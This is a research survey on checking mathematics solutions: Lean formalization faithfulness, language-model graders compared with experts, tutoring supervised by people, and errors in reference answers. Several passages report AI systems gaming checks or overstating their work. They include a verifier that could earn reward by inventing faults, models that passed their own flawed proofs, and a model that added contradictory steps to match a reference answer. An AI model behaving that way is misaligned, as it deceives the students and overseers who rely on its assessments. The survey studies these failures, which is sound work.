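The Lean system was least reliable on very easy problems. On a set of ten, only about 82 percent of its acceptances were right. For example, Lean can calculate the greatest common divisor of three numbers without help, so the theorem passes even if the model's solution explains nothing. On harder problems Lean needs the lemmas, so it usually can't prove the theorem when the solution is bad.

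The system could not handle geometry or most higher mathematics, because Lean lacked the necessary theorems and concepts or made them hard to express. It also failed when the solving model could not follow the required structure, which happened with many olympiad problems. These limitations may matter more for a university course than the error rates.

### How often a compiling statement is unfaithful

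*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models correctly translate the statement itself into Lean. It used 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. With search tools and Lean's error messages, GPT-5.2 produced a version that compiled for 198 of them (87 percent).

Of the 198 translations that compiled, 131 passed a test of faithfulness, which required at least 9 out of 10 points from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People reviewed all 67 that failed. Most reviewers agreed with the rejection in 54 cases and judged the other 13 faithful. An expert also checked 70 of the accepted translations and found three wrong. Overall, about 30 percent of the translations that compiled were unfaithful.

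One of the 54 concerned a set of matrices that contains the product of any two members and the inverse of every member. The textbook concludes that the set contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looked the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix as the zero matrix if no true inverse exists. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions but does not contain the identity. A reader who knows linear algebra but not this convention would probably miss the error.

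Mohammad and Sheikh found a similar problem in a small pilot study. When one leading translation system turned graduate-level analysis into formal statements, 19 percent of those statements had a different meaning from the original, for instance because the system had dropped an assumption or changed the order of "for every" and "there exists".

Lean's error messages caused many of the unfaithful translations in the GPT-5.2 experiment, much as they did in LeanSide. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and 45 of them passed the test of meaning. With error messages as its only tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and 127 passed. The number that compiled but failed the test rose from 9 to 76. When the model could see error messages, 83 percent of its runs with one or two steps ended in an accepted statement, but only 11.5 percent of long repair sessions, those with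 19 or more steps, did.

Newer models translate far better. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same statements, with one attempt each and no tools. Their translations compiled for 94 and 96 percent of the statements, and GPT-5.2 judged 83 percent faithful for each model. A closer review of the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected found only four real errors. In most of the other cases, GPT-5.2 was wrong or the textbook statement was defective.

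This review didn't cover the accepted translations, and it relied partly on Claude Opus 5.5, which was therefore checking some of its own work. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have been trained on them. Even so, translation errors in standard textbook statements now seem much rarer than the GPT-5.2 figures suggest.

A rejection means less when translators are this good. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, and let r and f be the judge's false rejection and false acceptance rates. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

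e(1 − f) / [e(1 − f) + (1 − e)r]

If r and f are both 10 percent and 30 percent of the translations are unfaithful, 79 percent of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1 percent of the translations are unfaithful, 8 percent of the rejections are correct. A judge that was useful for GPT-5.2 can therefore produce mostly false alarms for its successors.

### Ways to catch an unfaithful translation

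The simplest way to get the statement of an exercise right is to have a person write or check it. A course reuses its exercises, so one careful check can serve many students. Sazonova and colleagues also recommend supplying a correct formal version of the main theorem. This doesn't help with the individual steps, which differ from one proof to the next.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a proof into small inferences and looks for the first error. It does this because a prover can miss a mistake when it checks several steps at once. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, showing that c follows from a doesn't show that either step is valid.

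For each suspicious inference, a model writes a Lean statement and another check scores its faithfulness. The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1: P for how well the assumptions match, C for the conclusion, and H for the statement as a whole, including the direction of the argument. The formula is

√(P × C) × H

If the translation keeps only half the assumptions but is otherwise perfect, the score is √0.5, or about 0.71. If it replaces the conclusion with a different one, C and the score are both 0. When the score is too low, the system rewrites the statement. The system relies on a result from Lean only if the statement is faithful.

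With GPT-5.4, the system correctly identified the first wrong step, or recognized that the proof had none, on 81.4 percent of 350 olympiad problems, compared with 72.3 percent when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university problems, the figures were 84.5 and 75.0 percent. A language model assigns the faithfulness scores, so Lean does not fully guarantee the result.

Mohammad and Sheikh propose checking whether a formal statement is faithful to the original theorem by testing its consequences. A model lists statements that should follow from the theorem and others that should not, and Lean tries to establish which ones follow from the formal statement. On a test set made mostly by planting errors in correct statements, the method caught 89.6 percent of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3 percent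 at the same false alarm rate.

This method has a logical problem. Any two provable statements imply each other, because each can be proved without assuming the other. The extreme value theorem and its trivial version with the swapped conclusion are both provable, so a perfect prover would prove them equivalent. The method can tell them apart only when Lean fails to find a proof within the 30-second limit, so a better prover could make the method less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also used Lean to compare translations, but they required the proof of each implication to use the other statement.

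### Formalizing a whole textbook

LeanSide sometimes rejected correct steps because the theorems they relied on were missing from both Mathlib and LeanSide's own library. Adding the contents of a course textbook to Lean would reduce this problem, but until recently it would have taken experts a very long time.

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, in one week. About 30,000 agents based on Claude 4.5 Opus worked in parallel on shared files. They wrote about 130,000 lines of Lean, covering all 340 definitions and theorems that the researchers had chosen as targets. The project cost about $100,000, or $300 per target.

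Some agents translated a chapter's definitions and theorems and left `sorry` in place of the proofs, and others filled in the proofs. Before any work entered the shared files, one reviewing agent compared the statements with the book and another checked the quality of the code. If either found a problem, the system sent the work back or discarded it.

Other projects were smaller or could draw more on existing material. One used a single agent to formalize the first chapters of a topology textbook. Another covered real and complex analysis, much of which was already in Mathlib. Gloeckle and colleagues deliberately chose a book whose contents were mostly missing from Mathlib, and gave their agents no internet access.

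With such a library, a checker could use a course's definitions and theorems, and a student could cite a theorem from the book without the checker having to prove it again. People would still have to decide how much detail a student must give. For LeanSide, they had to decide which lemmas belonged in the marking scheme and which ones students could skip.

Someone would also have to check that the formal statements are faithful to the book. The reviewing agents came from the same system as the translators, so their approval is not an independent check. The kernel checks the proofs, but a person would have to read the definitions and theorem statements. At five minutes each, 340 of them would take about 28 hours. The researchers have published a website that makes the comparison easier by showing the book and its Lean version side by side.

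## Written solutions graded by language models

A model grader, a language model used for marking, can read a solution as written, whereas Lean can check it only after someone has translated it into Lean's formal language. The grader may have a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. Unlike Lean's checks, its marks are not guaranteed to be correct. In the MIT curriculum study, for example, GPT-4 gave full marks to its own answers even when the questions were unanswerable.

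### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, so someone has to read the working. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solve 146 competition problems whose answers were numbers or formulas. The models got 117 right, but mathematics graduate students who read the solutions judged the reasoning sound in 49.6 percent of those 117. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models gave 13 correct answers, none with sound reasoning.

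In one of the problems, a function f has f(0) = 1008 and satisfies two conditions for every real x:

f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)

f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5)

The problem is to find f(2016)/2016. The model assumed that f was quadratic, worked out the coefficients from the two conditions and got the correct answer, 504. But f need not be quadratic. The model's function still meets both conditions if sin(πx/2) is added to it, because this term has the same value at x, x + 4 and x + 12.

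A valid solution adds the first condition at x, x + 4 and x + 8 to get f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x + 5). The second condition requires the same difference to be at least 6(x + 5), so all the inequalities must be equalities. Each step of 4 therefore adds exactly 2(x + 1), and 504 such steps lead from f(0) to f(2016). The model's method would also have produced a number for f(2017), although the conditions do not determine that value.

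The figure of 49.6 percent also depends on how strict the readers were. They marked down a solution about the chance that a randomly changing password returns in week 7. The model had correctly calculated this chance week by week as 61/243. It then added a general formula, which the answer didn't depend on. The formula had a wrong sign, but the model also dropped a minus sign while evaluating it, so the two mistakes cancelled out.

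*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies the errors in 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer. Only two errors undermined the argument for that answer. Eight were in attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the conclusion.

Newer models are less likely to reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues picked 32 questions on which a small model had reached the right answer only by faulty reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates should be lower on ordinary coursework, since the researchers chose the questions to bring out this kind of error.

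The researchers describe six patterns, including numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and the "miracle step", where the correct result appears without a derivation. Many miracle steps probably come from memorized answers. When the researchers made the small model answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of the problems with other faults.

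More recently, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to look for defects in Nemotron 3 Super's solutions to the 2026 AIME competition. Nemotron got 80 percent of the answers right. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution when the answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong. By the panel's count, then, at most 17 percent of the solutions with right answers had a fatal defect.

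### University proofs marked by experts and by models

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and model marking at university level. Its 272 problems cover ten subjects at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Two experts marked each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Marks ran from 0 to 1, and 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs.

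Seven model graders then marked the same proofs. The table shows three of them. The whole numbers in it follow from the reported rates.

| Grader | Proofs passed (%) | Flawed proofs passed (%) | Sound proofs failed (%) | Passed proofs that were sound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | 9 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | 2 | 73 |

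The third column is the false acceptance rate f, and the fourth is the false rejection rate r. Of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro passed, 83 percent were sound, compared with 68 percent of all proofs. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It wrongly passed about 13 of every 100 proofs and wrongly failed about 8.

The graders tended to be too generous, but this varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's average was 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's was 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the models mark down solutions in this subject for leaving out routine steps that experts don't need written out. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks were close to the experts' in most subjects.

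Combinatorics was also hard for the models that wrote the proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every problem on ordinary differential equations but only 27.3 percent of those in combinatorics. This partly explains the graders' inflated marks in combinatorics, because only flawed proofs can be marked too high, and combinatorics had many of them.

Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of 0.16 and 0.17), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

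Each model grader used two marking schemes per problem. The expert scheme allowed steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course scheme followed textbook definitions and penalized students for citing advanced theorems without proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert scheme and 0.67 under the course scheme. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions barely change how a model marks.

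That conclusion is hard to draw from these figures because the human experts used only the expert scheme. A grader that applied the stricter course scheme perfectly should agree less with the experts. The model graders did give slightly lower marks under the course scheme. For example, the average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 to 0.926. Without human marks under the course scheme, nobody can tell whether this drop was large enough.

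### Requiring several graders to agree

A teacher who cannot afford a leading model could combine several cheap ones. Grayzel (2026) tested this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B to grade 1,000 olympiad proofs that people had already marked. The models were given a reference proof and a general four-level scale from incorrect to correct, but not the marking schemes for the individual problems.

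Grayzel reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of passed proofs that are sound, which is the probability the trust formula gives. Recall is the share of sound proofs that pass, or 1 − r. People had passed 341 of the 1,000 proofs, so the reported rates correspond to the following counts.

| Rule for passing a proof | Sound proofs passed, of 341 | Flawed proofs passed, of 659 | Precision | Recall |
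|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three graders pass it | 265 | 45 | 0.855 | 0.777 |
| At least two pass it | 311 | 107 | 0.744 | 0.912 |

Requiring all three to agree, instead of taking a majority vote, cuts f from 16 to 7 percent but raises r from 9 to 22 percent. This rule suits a student who wants to rely on a pass. The majority vote is a better fit for a teacher who will reread every failed proof anyway.

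Even under the strict rule, about one passed proof in seven was flawed, partly because two thirds of all the graded proofs were flawed. If a model wrote sound proofs 80 percent of the time and the graders' error rates stayed the same, about 98 percent of the passed proofs would be sound. Those rates might change, though, because a stronger model's mistakes are often harder to spot.

The cheap graders did about as well as the expensive ones at deciding whether a proof should pass or fail. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decision on 87.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84 percent. These differences are within the margin of error. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a sixth of a cent per proof, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 16 cents. The expensive models were better at ranking proofs by quality, which matters more for giving partial credit.

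### Grading with and without a reference

Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which cheap graders without a reference proof were about 10 percent less accurate than leading models. The gap disappeared when the cheap graders had a reference.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. This gave 48 solutions, each worth 0 to 7 points. Models marked each one twice, first with a reference solution and marking scheme and then with neither.

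The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalizes large differences in marks more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76, while the best model without a reference or marking scheme reached 0.53. When given both, all the models stayed below 0.70, which some researchers treat as the minimum for automatic marking. The reference and marking scheme raised agreement by only 0.06 on average.

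Some small models did worse with the reference. They could not follow it and invented content instead. Stronger models generally marked too generously. Even with the reference and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro's marks were about 1.4 points too high on average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was an exception and marked about 0.6 points too low.

Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then repeatedly judged how fair one of these marks was, with more of the attempts going to the marks that looked most plausible. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.46 with an ordinary majority vote to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.41 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started at 0.66, did not improve. The method needs a reference solution, so students without one can't use it.

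With only 48 solutions to six problems, differences of a few hundredths mean little. The errors were also planted by people. But the gap between 0.53 and 0.76 is large, and no model closed it.

The form of the reference solution also matters. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked older models to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. On a set of harder school problems, GPT-4o found it 39 percent of the time without a reference and 44 percent with one. The figure rose to 49 percent when GPT-4o first used the reference to write a corrected version of the student's own solution. A reference that uses a different method shares few steps with the student's work, so there is less to compare.

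### A feedback system at Imperial College London

A course has an advantage over a student working alone, because the teacher sets the questions and can prepare each one in advance. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, built a system for this and tried it on Lambda Feedback, Imperial College London's homework platform for mathematics. It works as follows:

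1. The teacher enters the question and any course conventions, such as which theorems students may use.
2. A reasoning model writes a solution in advance.
3. A model turns a general marking scheme into one for this question.
4. When a student submits a proof, a model compares it with the scheme and writes feedback. It gives no grade and no corrected proof.

The instructions for each step are in ordinary English, so a teacher can change them without programming. In the trial, nobody edited the solutions from step 2.

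For the evaluation, three students on the team wrote 65 solutions to first-year exercises, some with deliberate mistakes. Human markers scored each solution twice on a scale from 0 to 5, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. The system's feedback contains no mark, so a second model inferred one from the question and the feedback, without seeing the student's proof. If the feedback is correct and clear, the inferred mark should match the human one. Gohr and colleagues used five models for this step and counted only the worst result.

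The best version used GPT-4.1, and its inferred marks had a correlation of 0.57 with the final human marks. The correlation between the two original sets of human marks was only 0.49. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 marks better than a person, because the final marks came from a careful review and are easier to match than one person's first attempt. The researchers had also used about half of the questions while developing the system.

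Most of the system's unjustified objections arose because it lacked information about the course, such as which earlier results students were allowed to cite. It also found real mistakes in a set of model solutions, including two solutions that proved the wrong statement.

The researchers then tried five unusual or difficult questions. One asked for a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are the sum of two primes. The submitted proof was short and correct. Every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, so infinitely many primes leave at least one of these remainders. Adding 5 to a prime with remainder 1, or 7 to a prime with remainder 5, gives a multiple of 6.

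GPT-4.1 rejected this proof. It told the student to use the infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3, but 3 is the only such prime. The mistake began in step 3, where GPT-4.1 wrote a marking scheme that rewarded an approach that doesn't work. The reasoning models o4-mini and GPT-5 accepted the proof.

GPT-4.1 gave poor feedback on all five questions, and the other two models did well on only two. GPT-5 did well on four when the system had it analyse the student's answer in detail before writing feedback. But the same arrangement had one of the lowest scores in the main evaluation, a correlation of 0.04, which came from the weakest of the five models that inferred marks. With the strongest, the correlation was 0.55. GPT-5's feedback may have been correct but too hard for a weak model to interpret.

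### Models trained to find faults in their own proofs

The developers of the systems described so far used general models and changed only their instructions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, instead trained a model to look for faults without a reference solution. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which had three parts.

Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers then trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's faults and gives it a score. Its reward was larger when its score was closer to the expert's.

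The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the faults. The second part therefore added another model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. With this check in training, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The third part trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Before this, when the researchers asked the model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was

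0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

The verifier scores the proof. The self-assessment's score starts at 1. The difference between the verifier's score and the model's own is subtracted, and the result is multiplied by the quality of the faults the self-assessment lists. In the table, this quality is assumed to be 1.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
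|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model always receives a higher reward for reporting a fault than for hiding it, and the highest reward for repairing it. The trained model can therefore revise a proof until it finds nothing more to correct.

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 assessments, for at most 16 rounds. Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 assessments, and that the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs of the others.

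The experts' marks matter most here, because the model was trained to satisfy a verifier with the same origins. Two competitions and 18 problems are a small sample. Still, the model can identify which of its own olympiad proofs are flawed, which GPT-4 could not do in 2023. This takes a lot of computation, since each problem requires thousands of assessments.

Simpler training has done much less to improve grading without a reference. Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on flawed proofs written by Claude Opus 4.6 and the marks for those proofs. With a reference and marking scheme, training raised the model's agreement with the correct marks from 0.36 to 0.47. Without them, training raised it only from −0.11 to 0.06, barely better than chance.

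### Whether graders and solvers share errors

Model graders cost little, return results within minutes, and are the only automatic checkers that can mark work written in ordinary language. They can also point to the step that went wrong. The main objection is that a grader may make the same errors as the model that wrote the solution.

Gonzalez and colleagues used the QEDBench proofs to test whether models favour work from their own family. After allowing for the quality of each proof and the general strictness of each grader, they found that being from the same family changed the marks by between −0.014 and +0.033, which is negligible.

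Models from different companies can still miss the same errors. Grayzel's three graders, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, passed about 18, 10 and 28 percent of the flawed proofs respectively, based on the reported rates. If their mistakes were independent, all three would have passed about three of the 659 flawed proofs, but they all passed the same 45. Shared misconceptions may not explain all 45, because some flaws are harder to find than others and a few of the human marks may be wrong. Whatever the cause, a second or third grader adds far less protection than it would if the graders' mistakes were independent.

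The Imperial College tests show how a gap in a model's knowledge affects its grading. One question described a planet where nobody dies and nobody may have more than two children. The submitted solution correctly kept the number of births the same in each generation, but it did not account for chance differences between the numbers of men and women, which would eventually stop all births. None of the three models identified this error. o4-mini's feedback stated that the population doubles every generation, and following it would have made the solution worse.

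This fits the analysis by Chen and colleagues, in which a checker without a reference can grade only as well as it can solve. But in tests by Srivatsa and colleagues, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the student's first error. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specifically for mathematics, solved one problem correctly on its own. When asked to correct a student's solution to the same problem, it left the wrong step in place and added contradictory steps later to reach the reference answer.

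## Tutors and graders who review each answer

A person can read a model's answer before a student sees it. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an education company that runs an online mathematics platform, tested this in British schools and reported the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM is a language model that Google trained for teaching.

### The LearnLM trial

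The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The pupils worked through short units of multiple-choice questions where each wrong option matched a common misconception. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then showed the same question again.

The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. Each wrong option had one hint, prepared in advance. For each tutoring session, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a tutor, so the same pupils and pool of 17 tutors took part in both kinds of session. The chat looked the same either way, and pupils knew only that their tutors might use AI.

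A supervised session worked as follows:

1. The platform sent LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the right answer.
2. LearnLM drafted a short message, usually a question that would lead the pupil to the mistake.
3. The tutor approved, edited or replaced the draft, and sent nothing that they would not have been happy to write themselves.
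4. The pupil received the tutor's version.

LearnLM thus had a reference answer to work from.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4 percent) unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. Half of the edits changed 59 characters or fewer, and the smallest ones mostly removed an emoji.

The most common reason for an edit was the pace of the conversation, which accounted for 44.3 percent of edits. LearnLM often kept asking for explanations after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 33.6 percent of edits made the facts or context clearer, and 19.5 percent changed the tone.

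After the trial, tutors reviewed the edits and found five factual errors. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another had Chinese characters in the middle of an English message. The other three got a detail of the question or the pupil's answer wrong, such as which option the pupil had chosen.

Five errors in 3,617 drafts is a rate of 0.14 percent, but the true rate may be higher. The review seems to have checked only the edited drafts for errors, so it would have missed any in the 2,691 that tutors sent unchanged. If the tutors overlooked half of LearnLM's errors, the true rate would be 0.28 percent. For the same reason, the trial doesn't measure the tutors' false acceptance rate.

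### How much the pupils learned

| Outcome after help | Written hint (%) | Human tutor (%) | Supervised LearnLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the answer on the second try | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

These figures account for differences in pupils' performance before the trial. A pupil who ruled out the first wrong option and guessed would correct the answer 33.3 percent of the time.

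Both kinds of tutoring were clearly better than hints at helping pupils correct their mistakes. This comparison slightly favours tutoring, because the researchers counted pupils who cancelled a tutoring session as having received a hint. The difference between supervised LearnLM and human tutors is less certain, with LearnLM ahead by 5.5 percentage points on the next unit (95 percent interval from −1.4 to 12.4).

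A tutor supervised the model whenever pupils used it, so the trial doesn't show how well LearnLM would teach alone.

### A low error rate over a school year

No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a blog post about the trial, considers what an error rate of 0.14 percent would mean for pupils who used such a chatbot without supervision. It assumes 50 messages per lesson, so the expected number of errors is 50 × 0.0014 = 0.07 per lesson, or about one every 14 lessons. With five lessons a week for 35 weeks, a pupil would see about 12 errors a year. In a class of 30, the chatbot would make about two errors per lesson.

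Five errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. With the usual margin of error, the rate could be from about 0.05 to 0.32 percent, or one error in every 6 to 45 lessons of fifty messages each. A typical session in the trial was much shorter, with about eight exchanges.

No More Marking points out that the trial's results don't include the human tutors' error rate, and that teachers make mistakes in class too. LearnLM may therefore be at least as accurate as the tutors who supervised it.

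### How often human graders agree

Human graders agree best when they only have to compare a short answer with a reference. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently judged 400 such answers and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.95).

Proofs are harder to mark consistently. When Gohr and colleagues evaluated their feedback system at Imperial College, the two human marks for a solution, out of 5, were identical in 32.3 percent of cases and within one point in 72.3 percent. In a proof-based course described in *When LLMs Help — and Hurt — Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a graduate and an undergraduate assistant agreed on 86.67 percent of their ratings of solution quality. The studies used different scales, and agreement is easier on a scale with fewer levels.

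Graders can disagree because one of them missed an error, as often happened with the two assistants, or because they see the same error but disagree about how serious it is. Gohr and colleagues cite a small study by Moore, in which four mathematics professors marked six proofs and the second kind of disagreement was more common. A second reader helps catch missed errors, but graders need a more precise marking scheme to agree on how many points to deduct for a known error.

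*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026) tested two marking schemes on a projectile problem from a first-year physics exam. Four instructors marked ten handwritten answers with a general scheme, which asked for an overall judgement of each skill, and then ten other answers with a checklist of specific steps. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all instructors give the same marks.

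| Answers | General scheme | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Middling | 0.28 | 0.89 |

The overall figure for the general scheme is high, but graders disagreed about partly correct work. One middling answer received 9, 11, 12 and 14 points out of 18. Only three answers counted as middling under this scheme, so the figure of 0.28 is very uncertain.

Graders may disagree with their own earlier marks. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), two people marked the same programming exam question twice, three days apart. Their marks changed more between sessions than ChatGPT's and Gemini's did, although a model's marks can be consistent and still wrong.

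### Wrong reference answers

Experts also write the reference answers, and some of these are wrong. In a sample of 100 undergraduate physics problems, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the 22 that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed and found that 18 of them were flawed. The other 78 may include more flawed problems.

One of the 18 questions asks whether a mass on a spring can return to its equilibrium position faster with less than critical damping. The reference answer is no, but a mass with less damping can reach that position sooner and swing past it. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting.

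A problem from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles lie between pairs of stars. The reference answer was −√2 because its writer made an arithmetic mistake in the last step. The right answer is 2 − √2. Checking the sign would have caught the mistake, since a cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative.

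Wrong reference answers also occur outside physics. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU contain errors. Its researchers removed 5.3 percent of 69,168 questions from 15 test sets. They removed 2.8 percent of the 7,017 questions in a mathematics test, nearly half of them because of a problem with the reference answer.

Textbook answers get less scrutiny. *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics* (2025) describes a test that compared a model's answers with the answer key of *Fundamentals of Physics*. The researchers did not check the key, because they assumed that a book with so many editions would have no errors left.

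One careful review can miss errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports invalid questions in two mathematics test sets that other researchers had already revised. Reviewers also disagree about what is wrong. Two physics doctoral students independently judged 196 of the cases that Ansari and colleagues examined and chose the same cause in 140 (71 percent). In 34 of the 56 disagreements, neither student blamed the model; one blamed the question and the other blamed the automatic grader.

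A teacher can catch some mistakes by writing out the full solution before finalizing the answer. The organizers of a workshop described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required this of everyone who contributed a question, and several found and corrected mistakes that way.

### What expert checking costs

Few researchers have timed expert checking. After the trial, the LearnLM team timed it in a simulation in which six tutors worked while six others played pupils.

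| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a session (minutes) | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Sessions at the same time | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervised sessions took longer, but tutors could handle more of them at once, so a tutor's time per session fell from about 1.7 minutes to 1.5. The model accounted for well under a penny of the £0.861 cost per session, and almost all the rest paid for the tutor. Reviewing every message therefore cost only 14 percent less than tutoring by hand.

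Marking takes longer. Chen and colleagues allowed three minutes for commenting on a circuit solution, and the QEDBench experts spent roughly 45 minutes per proof, including second marking. Marking a proof would cost about £26 at the £35.29 an hour that the LearnLM team assumed for tutors, compared with at most 16 cents for the model graders in Grayzel's tests.

Students also pay for human marking by waiting. Gohr and colleagues report that feedback on university mathematics homework often takes one or two weeks.

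### Reviewing only flagged answers

An expert can cover more answers in the same time if a model marks all of them and the expert reviews only the doubtful ones. In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) tested this on 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams at ETH Zurich. GPT-6 Astra marked each exam against the worked solutions and a list of 95 criteria. It flagged any part that needed human review, for instance because the writing was illegible or the student had given two conflicting answers.

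The unflagged parts contained 62.8 percent of the marking decisions, but the time saved may be more or less than that because some decisions take longer than others. Kortemeyer compared the model's total marks with the teaching assistants' using R², which is 1 when the two sets of marks, plotted against each other, fall on a straight line. R² was 0.937 for the whole exams and 0.980 for the unflagged parts.

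An earlier system flagged an exam when repeated runs gave it different marks. This raised R² only slightly, from 0.459 to 0.491. When the system misread the handwriting, every run started from the same wrong text and gave a similar mark.

Even when an AI grader is good at flagging doubtful marks for human review, it misses some errors. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 mark 1,898 question parts from the exams used to select India's Physics Olympiad team. The model was confident about 1,724 of them and did not flag them for review. In 87 of those (5 percent), its mark differed from the official one by more than a point. Judging by the rounded error rates in the paper, the flagged parts contained only about 40 percent of all such differences.

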